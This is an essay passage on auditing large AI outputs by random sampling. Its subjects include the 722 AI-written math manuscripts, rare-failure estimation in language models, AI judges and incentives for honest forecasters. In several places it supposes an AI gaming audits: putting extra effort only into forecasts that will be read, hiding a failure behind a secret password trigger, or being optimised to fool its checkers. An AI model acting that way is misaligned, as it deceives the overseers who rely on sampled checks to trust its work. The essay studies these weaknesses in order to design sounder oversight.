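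Officials also commit to the results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine. In Colorado, they roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random draw. The city could easily do the same by requiring the AI to hand over all million forecasts before the official rolls the dice. If the AI wrote each forecast only on request, it could put more effort into the 300 that people were going to read, and those would no longer represent the rest.

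Another difference from elections is that an auditor who cannot confirm a result from a sample orders a full hand count. Checking every forecast for the city would take 500 working years, so if the sample fails, the plan can only be sent back.

### The 722 manuscripts

A more recent case is more like the city. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes them as purported progress on 372 problems. Each manuscript is a part, and it is bad if its main claim is wrong or its proof doesn't work.

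How many would mathematicians have to check to be 95% confident that at most 7, or about 1%, are bad? They would have to rule out 8. The collection is small enough that the exact formula matters. The chance that 8 bad manuscripts all escape a sample of $n$ is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{7}\frac{722-n-j}{722-j},$$

which is 5.03% at $n=224$ and 4.95% at $n=225$. So 225 error-free checks are enough. The rule of three would have asked for 300, because it ignores the fact that each check noticeably shrinks the pile of unread manuscripts. To be 95% sure of finding a single bad one, they would need to check 686.

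Experts usually take months or even years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At one month each, the 225 checks in the sample would take a single mathematician almost 19 years.

Computers have already done some of the checking. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. The announcement gives no count, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the repository puts the share of main results with such a proof at about 42%. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, also puts it at less than half. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*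 repeats a company representative's rougher figure of about 50% published without full verification.

If 42% of the manuscripts are formally proved and we trust those proofs completely, about 419 manuscripts remain. Checking 130 of these and finding no errors would be enough to put an upper limit of 7 on the number of bad ones. This is stratified sampling in which a machine checks every manuscript in one group.

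A Lean proof doesn't quite deserve complete trust, though, because Lean verifies the statement somebody typed into it, which may not be the statement in the paper. The model's earlier solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, shows how this can happen. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. That result isn't among the 722, but it suggests a second check for the formalised group, comparing what Lean verified with what the manuscript claims, which would take much less work than the first.

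Errors soon emerged, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

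These errors show how strict it is to require a clean sample. Even if the three withdrawn manuscripts had been the only bad ones, a random sample of 225 would have missed all of them only about a third of the time, so a collection with less than half a percent of errors would probably have failed the test. One error wouldn't make the sample worthless, but it would raise the limit from 7 to 13. If the 14 revised manuscripts also count as bad, the chance of a clean sample falls below 1 in 500. The checkers would have to decide whether to count them before drawing the sample, since a corrected citation and a repaired proof are very different faults.

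Readers' later findings are harder to interpret because nobody drew a random sample. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. He was judging their interest and status, not verifying the proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about manuscripts without a Lean proof.

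The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a more optimistic view in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). He argues that the model's own verification must be pretty good, because many mathematicians are eager to find a mistake and would otherwise have found a lot more by now. He also notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. The lack of further reported mistakes is evidence, but its strength depends on how many proofs people have read to the end and how often they catch a flaw when they do, and neither number is public. If experts have read only 30 of the unformalised proofs and found no new errors, then by the rule of three up to about 10% could still be wrong, even on the generous assumption that they chose those 30 at random.

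Some checks may not produce a verdict. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The model may have caught a real error or raised a false alarm. A paper that an expert can't follow should not count as a passed check. Election auditors sensibly treat a ballot they can't find as evidence against the reported winner. Under the same convention, the collection would probably fail very early.

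The 722 manuscripts are a selected set. International Business Times reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. A sample from the 722 can put an upper bound on the number of errors in that collection, but it can't show how often the model fails on new problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve.

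### Failures too rare for any affordable sample

Under the rule of three, it takes $3/p$ clean checks to rule out a failure rate of $p$, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million checks. An AI system that failed at that rate would still fail a thousand times in a billion answers. The official might also use the AI's forecasts for the unread pages to predict how the checkers would have judged them, but these predictions are least reliable for kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures that never appear in the sample.

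One way is to record more than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who tests a language model on a small set of queries before releasing it. The model may answer every test query safely, but each query still has some probability, which they call its elicitation probability, of producing a harmful answer. For a specific harmful text, the developer can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or word fragment. So a test with no harmful answers still gives a probability for every query, and a few will be much higher than the rest.

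They found that the highest elicitation probability rises predictably with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests plotting $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for the most dangerous queries against the logarithm of the number of queries, where $p$ is a query's elicitation probability. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which one can extend to larger numbers of queries. In a made-up example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has $-\ln p = 16$, or about a one in nine million chance of a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has $-\ln p = 8$, or about one in 3,000. If $-\ln p$ continues to halve with each tenfold increase, it will be 4 at 10,000 queries, 2 at 100,000 and 1 at a million. At a million queries, the worst one would draw out the harmful answer more than a third of the time, although the developer might never have seen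 a harmful answer in testing.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on query volumes up to a thousand times larger than those they were fitted to. The forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions. But the method works only if the released model receives the same sort of queries as in the test and the trend continues. If someone had deliberately hidden a failure behind a secret password, the model would probably show no trend until a query contained the password.

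The checkers in the city could try something similar by giving each of their 300 pages a risk score instead of a pass, and tracking how quickly the highest scores rise as they read more. Going from 300 pages to a million would be about a 3,300-fold increase, slightly beyond the range that Jones and colleagues tested. I would not rely heavily on the tail of those scores, though, because a resident's risk score is somebody's opinion about a plan, while a language model's probabilities are facts about how it will behave.

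Another approach is to look inside the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on more than four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities of its outputs, and chose outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method a budget equivalent to only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, the rare output usually never appears, so ordinary sampling estimates its probability as zero.

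They compared two alternatives to ordinary sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, draws more of those, and gives each a lower weight to correct for drawing it too often. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes just before choosing an output, and estimates the rare output's probability from the tail. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary sampling. This result is slightly disappointing for anyone worried about hidden failures, because importance sampling relies on finding inputs that come close to triggering the failure, and nobody may be able to find them.

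### The matching sampling principle

Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, have since turned to simpler models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, he describes the conjecture that now guides them, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for anything random sampling can estimate, some "mechanistic" algorithm that works from the model's structure can do at least as well. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) credits this narrower goal with the fastest progress its author had seen at ARC since 2022.

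*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent personal overview by an ARC researcher, gives a more careful version. For any architecture and any desired precision, there should be a mechanistic estimator that performs at least as well as sampling on average over random models of that architecture. The author admits that nobody at ARC has a clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Making a claim about the other 999,700 pages because 300 were clean would break that rule.

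His example is to estimate an average score over the whole numbers below $2^{30}$, which is about a billion. Each number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Suppose someone tries 1,000 random numbers and gets 520 pluses and 480 minuses. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that pluses and minuses are equally common and that one score reveals nothing about another. The 1,000 known scores then add 40 to the total and the rest are expected to add zero, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero, and the sampling estimate's error will be more than a thousand times that distance.

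The 1,000 numbers can be chosen at random. The only difference is what one concludes about the rest. The presumption could be wrong, and the estimator might then do terribly. ARC answers that there would have to be a reason for the failure, which someone could in principle give the estimator as advice.

One might use the same idea to estimate the rate of a failure too rare to observe. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the grid, the main generator and the backup all fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three systems fail together on one day in a billion. Observing that would take millions of years, but a few thousand days of records for each system would give decent estimates of the three separate rates, which one can then multiply. The result would be far too low for the plan that takes both generators out of service in March,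 because a grid failure alone would then cut the power.

ARC's clearest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks that pass numbers through successive layers. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running the network. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the cumulants of each layer in turn. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance. On average over random weights, the algorithm reaches a given precision with less computation than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a set of linear inequalities, or the number of ways to satisfy a random set of logical conditions.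 In both, as in the hospital, many things have to be true at once. ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random perceptrons.

"At least as well as sampling" is a weaker guarantee for rare failures than it may sound. The LessWrong explainer *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens on very few combinations. Guessing that it never opens takes no work and is almost exactly right in absolute terms. If the true rate is $p$, that guess has a squared error of $p^2$, while a sample of $n$ has an expected squared error of about $p/n$. Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero until $n$ exceeds $1/p$, and a mechanistic method could beat a small sample on this measure without showing whether the failure can happen. For a rate of one in a million, the method would have to match a sample of well over a million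 before its success meant much.

Random networks also differ greatly from the ones people use. Training puts structure into a network, and an estimator built for random weights could be badly wrong about a trained network. ARC hopes to watch the training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and give it to the estimator as advice. The overview says that ARC doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

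Even the full programme would leave some room for ordinary sampling. ARC accepts that people can learn only by observation how often users ask an AI for homework help or relationship advice. The overview treats the model differently from the world because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. By the same reasoning, the city could safely use samples to learn how often its residents fall ill, but would want another way to understand the plan itself. For a neural network, that other way starts from a complete list of its weights, but nobody has a comparable description of a city.

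## Covering the unchecked parts with predicted judgements

A clean sample of 300 pages limits how many bad parts the city can contain, but the official still has no verdict on any particular resident among the 999,700 whose pages nobody read. He could get one by asking forecasters to predict the checkers' judgement of every page, and then having the checkers examine a random few. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who was then building a forecasting application, called this procedure prediction-augmented evaluation.

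His example is a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. Many people trust her scores, but she is slow and there are far too many papers. So forecasters get a month to predict her score for each of 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible score. At the end of the month, she picks ten papers at random and scores them. After several such rounds, anyone can see how accurate the forecasters are and how best to combine their predictions, and the predictions for the other ninety papers can stand in for her scores. She can also be more thorough, because scoring ten papers at 40 hours each takes her no longer than scoring a hundred at four hours each.

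The procedure applies a judgement to more cases without making it more accurate, because the forecasters are predicting what Samantha will say, not how good a paper is. If she underrates papers on unfashionable subjects, a good forecaster will predict low ratings for them. Similarly, if the city's checkers can't recognise a resident who has been quietly manipulated, accurate forecasters will predict that he passes.

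Gooen suggested that AI systems could eventually do the predicting, which makes the idea similar to Arbital's proposal for a machine that predicts a person's answers and acts on them. In the city, the AI would then make two predictions for each resident. The first is the forecast of how her life will go, such as the 3% chance that the dialysis patient will be badly off. The second is her predicted verdict, which is what the AI expects a checker to conclude after reading that forecast.

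The economist Robin Hanson proposed a slower version for academic papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being selected for study in, say, 30 years. Historians would then rank the selected papers against others of their time, taking into account how influential each would have been if more people had noticed it. The historians would know far more than any present-day reviewer because they could see which ideas had lasted. In the meantime, people could trade bets on a paper's rank that would count only if the paper was selected. People could use the prices right away, and traders could sell their bets early.

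### Random checks and chosen checks

Gooen also considered letting the judge pick the predictions that look most doubtful. She should find more mistakes per hour this way, but forecasters would have reason to work hardest on the papers they expect her to pick. Her results would also be hard to generalise. Suppose the forecasters are wrong by three points on ten strange papers and by half a point on the other ninety. If Samantha picks the ten strange ones, she sees an average error of three points, but the average over all hundred is 0.75.

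She can favour the doubtful papers and still learn about the rest if she gives every paper a known chance of selection. For example, each strange paper might have a 50% chance and each ordinary one a 5% chance, so that she still reads about ten. Each strange paper she reads then stands for two papers, and each ordinary one for twenty. Weighting the errors this way gives an unbiased estimate of the overall average, though a rough one because she reads so few ordinary papers. She can't rule out any papers entirely, because then she would learn nothing about the errors on those.

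### The trial with a history book

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books, was the judge in a small trial of the procedure. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain before the industrial revolution had a legal climate more favourable to industry than the Continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She spent a total of six hours researching eight of the ten claims, drawn at random.

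The organisers measured accuracy with a log score, which is roughly the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the answer Van Nostrand eventually reached. Zero is a perfect score. The combined prediction of 19 forecasters from a forecasting network averaged about −0.5, comparable to giving 70% to something that then happens. Crowdworkers recruited online scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event 5%. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates also scored about −4, so the network forecasters predicted her considered view much better than she did.

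The comparison between the two groups isn't fair. The crowdworkers didn't know who would judge the claims, and they put in less effort. The organisers added them only after the original trial had finished, and described the whole project as an exploration rather than an experiment. They also doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results.

A more serious problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before she reached her verdicts. The organisers had removed the explicit predictions and opinions but left in the sources and models. Reading them saved her up to an hour on some claims but may also have steered her towards the forecasters' conclusions, in which case their accuracy was partly self-fulfilling. She changed none of her answers when she later saw the full predictions, and she stayed consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims. That is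 some evidence that her verdicts were stable, but the comments could have influenced the later answers as much as the earlier ones.

The organisers also estimated that the predictions cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, without counting their own time, so she could have judged all ten claims for less. They replied that forecasters can work in parallel, and that they hadn't tried to keep costs down. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, which would cost about 13% as much as asking her if all 19 forecasters cost the same. However, the first person to answer most questions was also one of the best forecasters, so two people picked at random might do much worse.

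AI forecasters are far cheaper, and some evidence suggests that they can predict verdicts. *RPRA* (2026) had language models predict, before answering a question, how another model acting as judge would score the answer. Large models did this well without special training. Smaller ones needed either further training, which raised their accuracy by as much as 52%, or a report card in the prompt, which raised it by as much as 55%. But a language model judge is probably much easier for a language model to predict than a historian with six hours to spend.

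### Correcting the predictions with a few verdicts

Suppose the checkers score each page from 0 to 100, and the official wants the average score for the whole city. He could average the AI's million predicted scores, but the result would be too high if the AI is too optimistic. Averaging only the 300 real scores would waste any useful information in the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a framework for using both sets of scores.

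Write $Y_i$ for the score a checker would give page $i$, $f_i$ for the AI's prediction of it, and $S$ for the random sample of $n$ pages. The estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The left-hand sum is the average prediction for everyone. The right-hand sum is the average amount by which the checkers' scores differed from the predictions on the pages they read. For example, suppose the AI's predictions average 72 across the city and 71 across the 300 sampled pages, while the checkers' scores for those pages average 66. The AI's predictions were five points too high on average for the sampled pages, so the estimate for the city is 72 − 5 = 67. This is one point above the checkers' average because, judging by the predictions, the sample included slightly more than its share of people with poor prospects.

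The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are. On average over random samples, the right-hand sum equals the AI's average error across the whole city, which is the amount that needs correcting. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the AI must not have used the sampled verdicts to make its predictions. If the AI revises its predictions to fit the 300 scores, its errors on those pages will shrink to almost nothing, and so will the correction, but the errors on the other 999,700 pages will remain. The city could use half of the verdicts to improve the predictions and keep the other half for the correction.

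Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise. Because the AI has predicted a score for every page, luck in the draw affects only the correction, and the variance of the estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$. The variance of the checkers' plain average is about $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. If the predictions are mostly noise, $Y-f$ varies more than $Y$ alone does, and the official would do better to ignore the AI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count:

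$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} f_i\right).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the checkers' plain average, and $\lambda=1$ gives the earlier formula, which *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the difference estimator. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the scores and the predictions, and $r$ is the correlation between them, the variance is about

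$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}.$$

This variance is smallest at $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)/n$. With the predictions, $n$ checks are therefore as precise as $n/(1-r^2)$ checks without them. The city's 300 checks are equivalent to 400 if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 1,580 if it is 0.9. In the second case, if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average falls from 1.15 points to 0.50. In practice, the official would have to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same 300 verdicts, so the guarantees hold only approximately in small samples.

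Gains in practice are often modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of five image-recognition models from a small number of human-labelled pictures, using each model's confidence in its own answers as the prediction. This improved precision about as much as adding 50% more labels would, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6 between predicted and actual correctness.

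### Why rare disasters stay hidden

The figure of 1,580 applies only to the average. Suppose the plan would harm 1,000 residents in a way the AI doesn't foresee, and checkers would score their pages 60 points below the predictions. These people are 0.1% of the city, so they lower its average by 0.06 points, about an eighth of the standard error. The chance that 300 random checks include none of them is 74%, the same as without predictions. The predictions therefore don't make the 300 checks any better at ruling out bad parts, and the rule of three still gives a limit of 1%.

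If the verdicts are simply "bad" or "not bad" and all 300 pages pass, the method fails. The verdicts don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure. The formula sets $\lambda$ to zero and gives an estimate of no bad pages with a margin of error of zero, which is far too confident.

The predictions can still help the checkers find bad parts, as long as the AI foresees some of them. Suppose 1,000 pages are bad and half of these are among the 10,000 with the worst predicted verdicts. A hundred random checks within that group would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one bad page, while a hundred random checks across the city would have about a 10% chance. So the official might make some of his checks in that group and the rest at random across the city. The predictions wouldn't help him find the other 500 bad pages, which the AI has wrongly predicted will pass.

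### When the judge is no better than what it judges

Developers of AI systems already use this kind of correction. Having experts grade thousands of a new model's answers is expensive, so developers have an older model grade most of them and use a few expert grades to correct its errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the AI judge agrees with the experts no more often than the new model answers correctly, then $r^2$ is at most one half, and adding the judge's grades helps no more than doubling the number of expert grades. No unbiased method that relies only on the right-or-wrong grades can do better, however many answers the judge grades.

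Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that approved everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time but provide no information. Any judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes. In a good case, it flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Then $r^2$ is 0.44, and each expert grade is worth 1.8 grades without the judge. If it instead makes its 100 mistakes by missing 50 wrong answers and flagging 50 right ones, each expert grade is worth only about 1.25.

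The same limit applies to the city, and it gets harder to overcome as the plan gets better. Suppose 0.5% of the pages are bad, and the AI correctly predicts 90% of the checkers' rejections but wrongly predicts rejection for 1% of the good pages. The AI then agrees with the checkers on almost 99% of pages, while predicting that every page will pass would agree with them on 99.5%. Across the city, the AI flags 4,500 bad pages and 9,950 good ones. The correlation is about 0.53, and 300 checks are worth about 415. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot here. Under the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the 300 checks would be worth only about 144 with $\lambda=1$.

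Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on two sets of questions, using models such as GPT-4 as judges. The gain stayed below a factor of two in every case except when leading models judged a much weaker one, LLaMa2-7b. These models are now well out of date, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so the limit still applies to newer judges when the models they judge have also improved.

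They also show that, without correction, a worse model can score higher than a better one. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and ten more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A loses marks on the five questions where it is right and the judge is wrong, so it scores 95. B loses marks on ten such questions and scores 90. An official who compared two city plans by their uncorrected predicted verdicts could likewise prefer the worse plan because it fails in ways the AI overlooks.

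The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing. It may well be easier to tell whether a resident has a home than to plan a city that houses everyone. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit rises to a factor of twenty. For the plan with 0.5% bad pages, the judge could then mispredict the checkers' verdicts on at most one page in 2,000.

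Adjusting an AI judge's scores to remove a known bias can make the judge worse, so some human verdicts are still needed to tell whether the adjustment will help. For example, AI judges tend to prefer long answers, so one could adjust their scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helped on one test, where the human verdicts didn't share the judge's preference. In a collection of machine-written summaries, however, the human scores also rose with length, and the adjustment reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%, although this was over only 20 articles.

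### Plans better than any before

The checkers' verdicts on earlier plans are an obvious source for the predicted verdicts. AI developers do something similar to save money on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models. They record the results of many older models on every question, give a new model only a few of the questions, and use the patterns in the old results to predict its score on the full set.

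*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on only 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. When models were split into old and new at random, averaging the new model's results on 50 random questions missed its true score by 4.8 percentage points. The best method missed by 2.7 points. It tried 10,000 random sets of questions and kept the one that best predicted the old models' overall scores.

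They then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what developers need when they release a new model. The plain average still missed by 4.6 points, but the method that had been best now missed by 12.8 points. Only one method, which used essentially the same correction as prediction-powered inference, still beat the plain average overall. It reduced the error by just 12.6%, about as much as asking 30% more questions would have.

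Zhang and colleagues also write that plain averaging with twice as many questions beats every method, even when the models are similar. This holds for the stronger models, where plain averaging had an error of 3.1 points and the corrected method had 4.0. But in their overall averages, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, lower than the 3.3 points for plain averaging with 100 random questions.

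Later work has improved the predictions without removing this weakness. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are informative about the overall score and don't duplicate one another. Using a tenth of the questions, their method had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a random sample. When they trained it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the best 30%, the error rose to 11.4 points. In that test, the random sample's error was 3.8 points and the corrected method's was 3.6, too close to show which was better.

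They also left out a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, and predicted that family's scores. The error barely changed. So the method worked for an unfamiliar developer, but not for models much better than the ones it had learned from. If predicted verdicts on city plans behave the same way, they should work for a new planner whose plans are about as good as earlier ones. They would be least reliable for a plan much better than any the checkers had seen, which is presumably what the official wanted from the AI.

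## Keeping forecasters honest when few forecasts are checked

An AI that tries to predict the checkers' verdicts can be wrong without lying. But a planner who wants his plan approved, or a forecaster who would rather skip the research, has a reason to report something other than what he believes. The city can pay for accuracy or punish lies, but both are harder when the checkers read only 300 pages in a million.

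### Paying for accuracy

Some obvious payment rules reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a resident has a 30% chance of being badly off, and the city will pay him £1 multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual outcome. If he reports 30%, he expects 58p. If he reports 0%, he expects 70p, because he gets the full £1 whenever the resident turns out fine.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects most by reporting the probability he believes. A standard example, used by Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, is the quadratic score:

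$$S(p,\omega) = 2p(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} p(\omega')^2.$$

Here $\omega$ is the actual result, $p(\omega)$ is the probability the forecaster gave it, and the sum runs over all possible results. If he believes 30% and reports it, he scores 0.02 if the resident is badly off and 0.82 if she isn't, so he expects 0.58. If he believes 30% but reports 3%, he scores −0.88 or 1.00 and expects only 0.43. In general, a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects to score $2(p-q)^2$ less than if he had reported $q$. A flat fee of $5 also counts as proper, since lying doesn't increase it, but it gives him no reason to be accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore look for strictly proper rules, under which only the honest report gives the highest expected score.

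Scoring a forecast requires an answer to compare it with. The answer could be what happens to the resident in year ten or the checker's verdict on her page, which comes much sooner.

Forecasters still do best by telling the truth when the city checks only a few forecasts. If the city checks each forecast with probability $a$, it can pay $S/a$ for each one it checks and nothing for the others. The expected payment is then $a \times S/a = S$, the same as if it checked everything. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this works even if verification is unlikely. For example, one could pay people for honest predictions about whether ten scientific studies will replicate, as long as somebody might try to replicate at least one of them.

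The forecaster must not know in advance which forecasts will be checked, or he could be honest about those 300 residents and say anything about the rest. If some forecasts are more likely to be checked than others, the city has to divide each checked forecast's score by its probability of being checked. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is most likely to mark, they will neglect the others unless marks on those count for correspondingly more. If the city official checks 100 of the forecasts for the 2,000 hospital patients and 200 of those for everyone else, he should divide the patients' scores by 0.05 and the others' by about 0.0002.

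If every forecast has the same chance of being checked, honesty still pays best without the division, but only slightly. At £10 a point, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 3% loses £1.46 on average if the city checks every page. With an audit probability of 0.0003 and no division, he loses 0.04 pence on average, which is less than even a minute of research would cost him.

Dividing the payment for each checked forecast by the audit probability restores the incentive but makes pay much more variable. For an honest forecast of 3%, the standard deviation of the payment rises from 0.32 points to about 57. If one forecaster writes all million pages and 300 are checked, most of this variation averages out, and the standard deviation of his total pay is about 2% of its expected value, assuming the residents' outcomes are independent. But if 1,000 forecasters write 1,000 pages each, about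 three quarters of them will be paid nothing because none of their pages will be checked.

This doesn't matter to a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about his average pay. A forecaster who dislikes risk may shade his reports towards 50%, which narrows the gap between his pay if the resident is badly off and his pay if she isn't. The city can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. He then either wins the prize or doesn't, so he wants the best chance of winning, whatever his attitude to risk.

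### Punishing lies

A single result can't show that a forecaster lied about a probability. But pages also contain definite claims, such as that the plan pays for a dialysis clinic, and the city can fine a planner who lies about those. Suppose a lie is worth $g$ to him, the fine is $F$, and the checkers recognise every lie they read. Lying doesn't pay if

$$aF > g.$$

With an audit probability of 0.0003, the fine for a lie has to exceed about 3,300 times the gain from it. If the checkers miss half of the lies they read, this rises to about 6,700 times.

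One might hope to do better by making a single discovered lie cost the planner everything, including his contract and whatever he gained from the lies that nobody found. If he tells 1,000 lies, the chance of drawing at least one is about 26%, and with 10,000 lies it is about 95%. This certainly makes large-scale fraud dangerous, but it doesn't do much about the first few lies. If his contract is worth $V$, his expected payoff from telling $k$ lies is about

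$$e^{-ak}(V + gk).$$

When $V$ is more than 3,300 times $g$, the forecaster's expected payoff is highest at $k=0$, so he tells the truth. When $V$ is less than that, his best number of lies is $1/a - V/g$. If the contract is worth 1,000 times as much as a lie, his expected payoff is highest at about 2,300 lies. He then has a roughly even chance of losing everything, but his expected payoff is about 65% higher than if he were honest. Telling 10,000 lies would leave him worse off than honesty. The threat of losing everything can therefore deter a very large fraud while leaving a moderate one profitable.

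The planner also can't lose more than he has, which economists call limited liability. If his firm has £5 million, the city can't collect a larger fine, so it can only deter lies worth up to £1,500 each. Deterring lies worth £15,000 would take an audit probability of 0.3%, or 3,000 checks. The city could offer bonuses instead, which work even if the planner has no money. But a bonus large enough to deter a gain of $g$ has to be about $3{,}300g$ for each checked page. Paying it on all 300 would cost the city about a million times $g$, the same as giving him $g$ for every page in the plan.

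Very large fines also endanger honest planners, because a single false alarm in 300 checks would ruin an honest planner. To keep that risk of ruin below 1%, the checkers can make at most about one false accusation per 30,000 pages.

### When a check is worth its cost

A branch of economics studies when someone should pay to verify a report. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, summarised by Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, one person insures another against changes in his wealth. Only the insured person knows his wealth unless the insurer pays to find out. If the insurer can't randomise, the best contract looks much like a loan. The borrower makes a fixed payment, and the lender examines his books only if he says he can't afford it, because that is the claim he might profit from making falsely. The planner, by contrast, is tempted to make every resident look well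 off. If he writes on a page that a resident will be badly off, the checkers can usually take his word for it.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. An auditor who checks every suspicious claim can skip some of the audits without making lying worthwhile, if caught liars end up much worse off than honest people. They also found that the auditor should reward people whose reports are confirmed by an audit. Moving some of the pay from unaudited reports to confirmed ones leaves honest people with the same pay on average, but makes lying less attractive because a liar who is audited never collects the reward.

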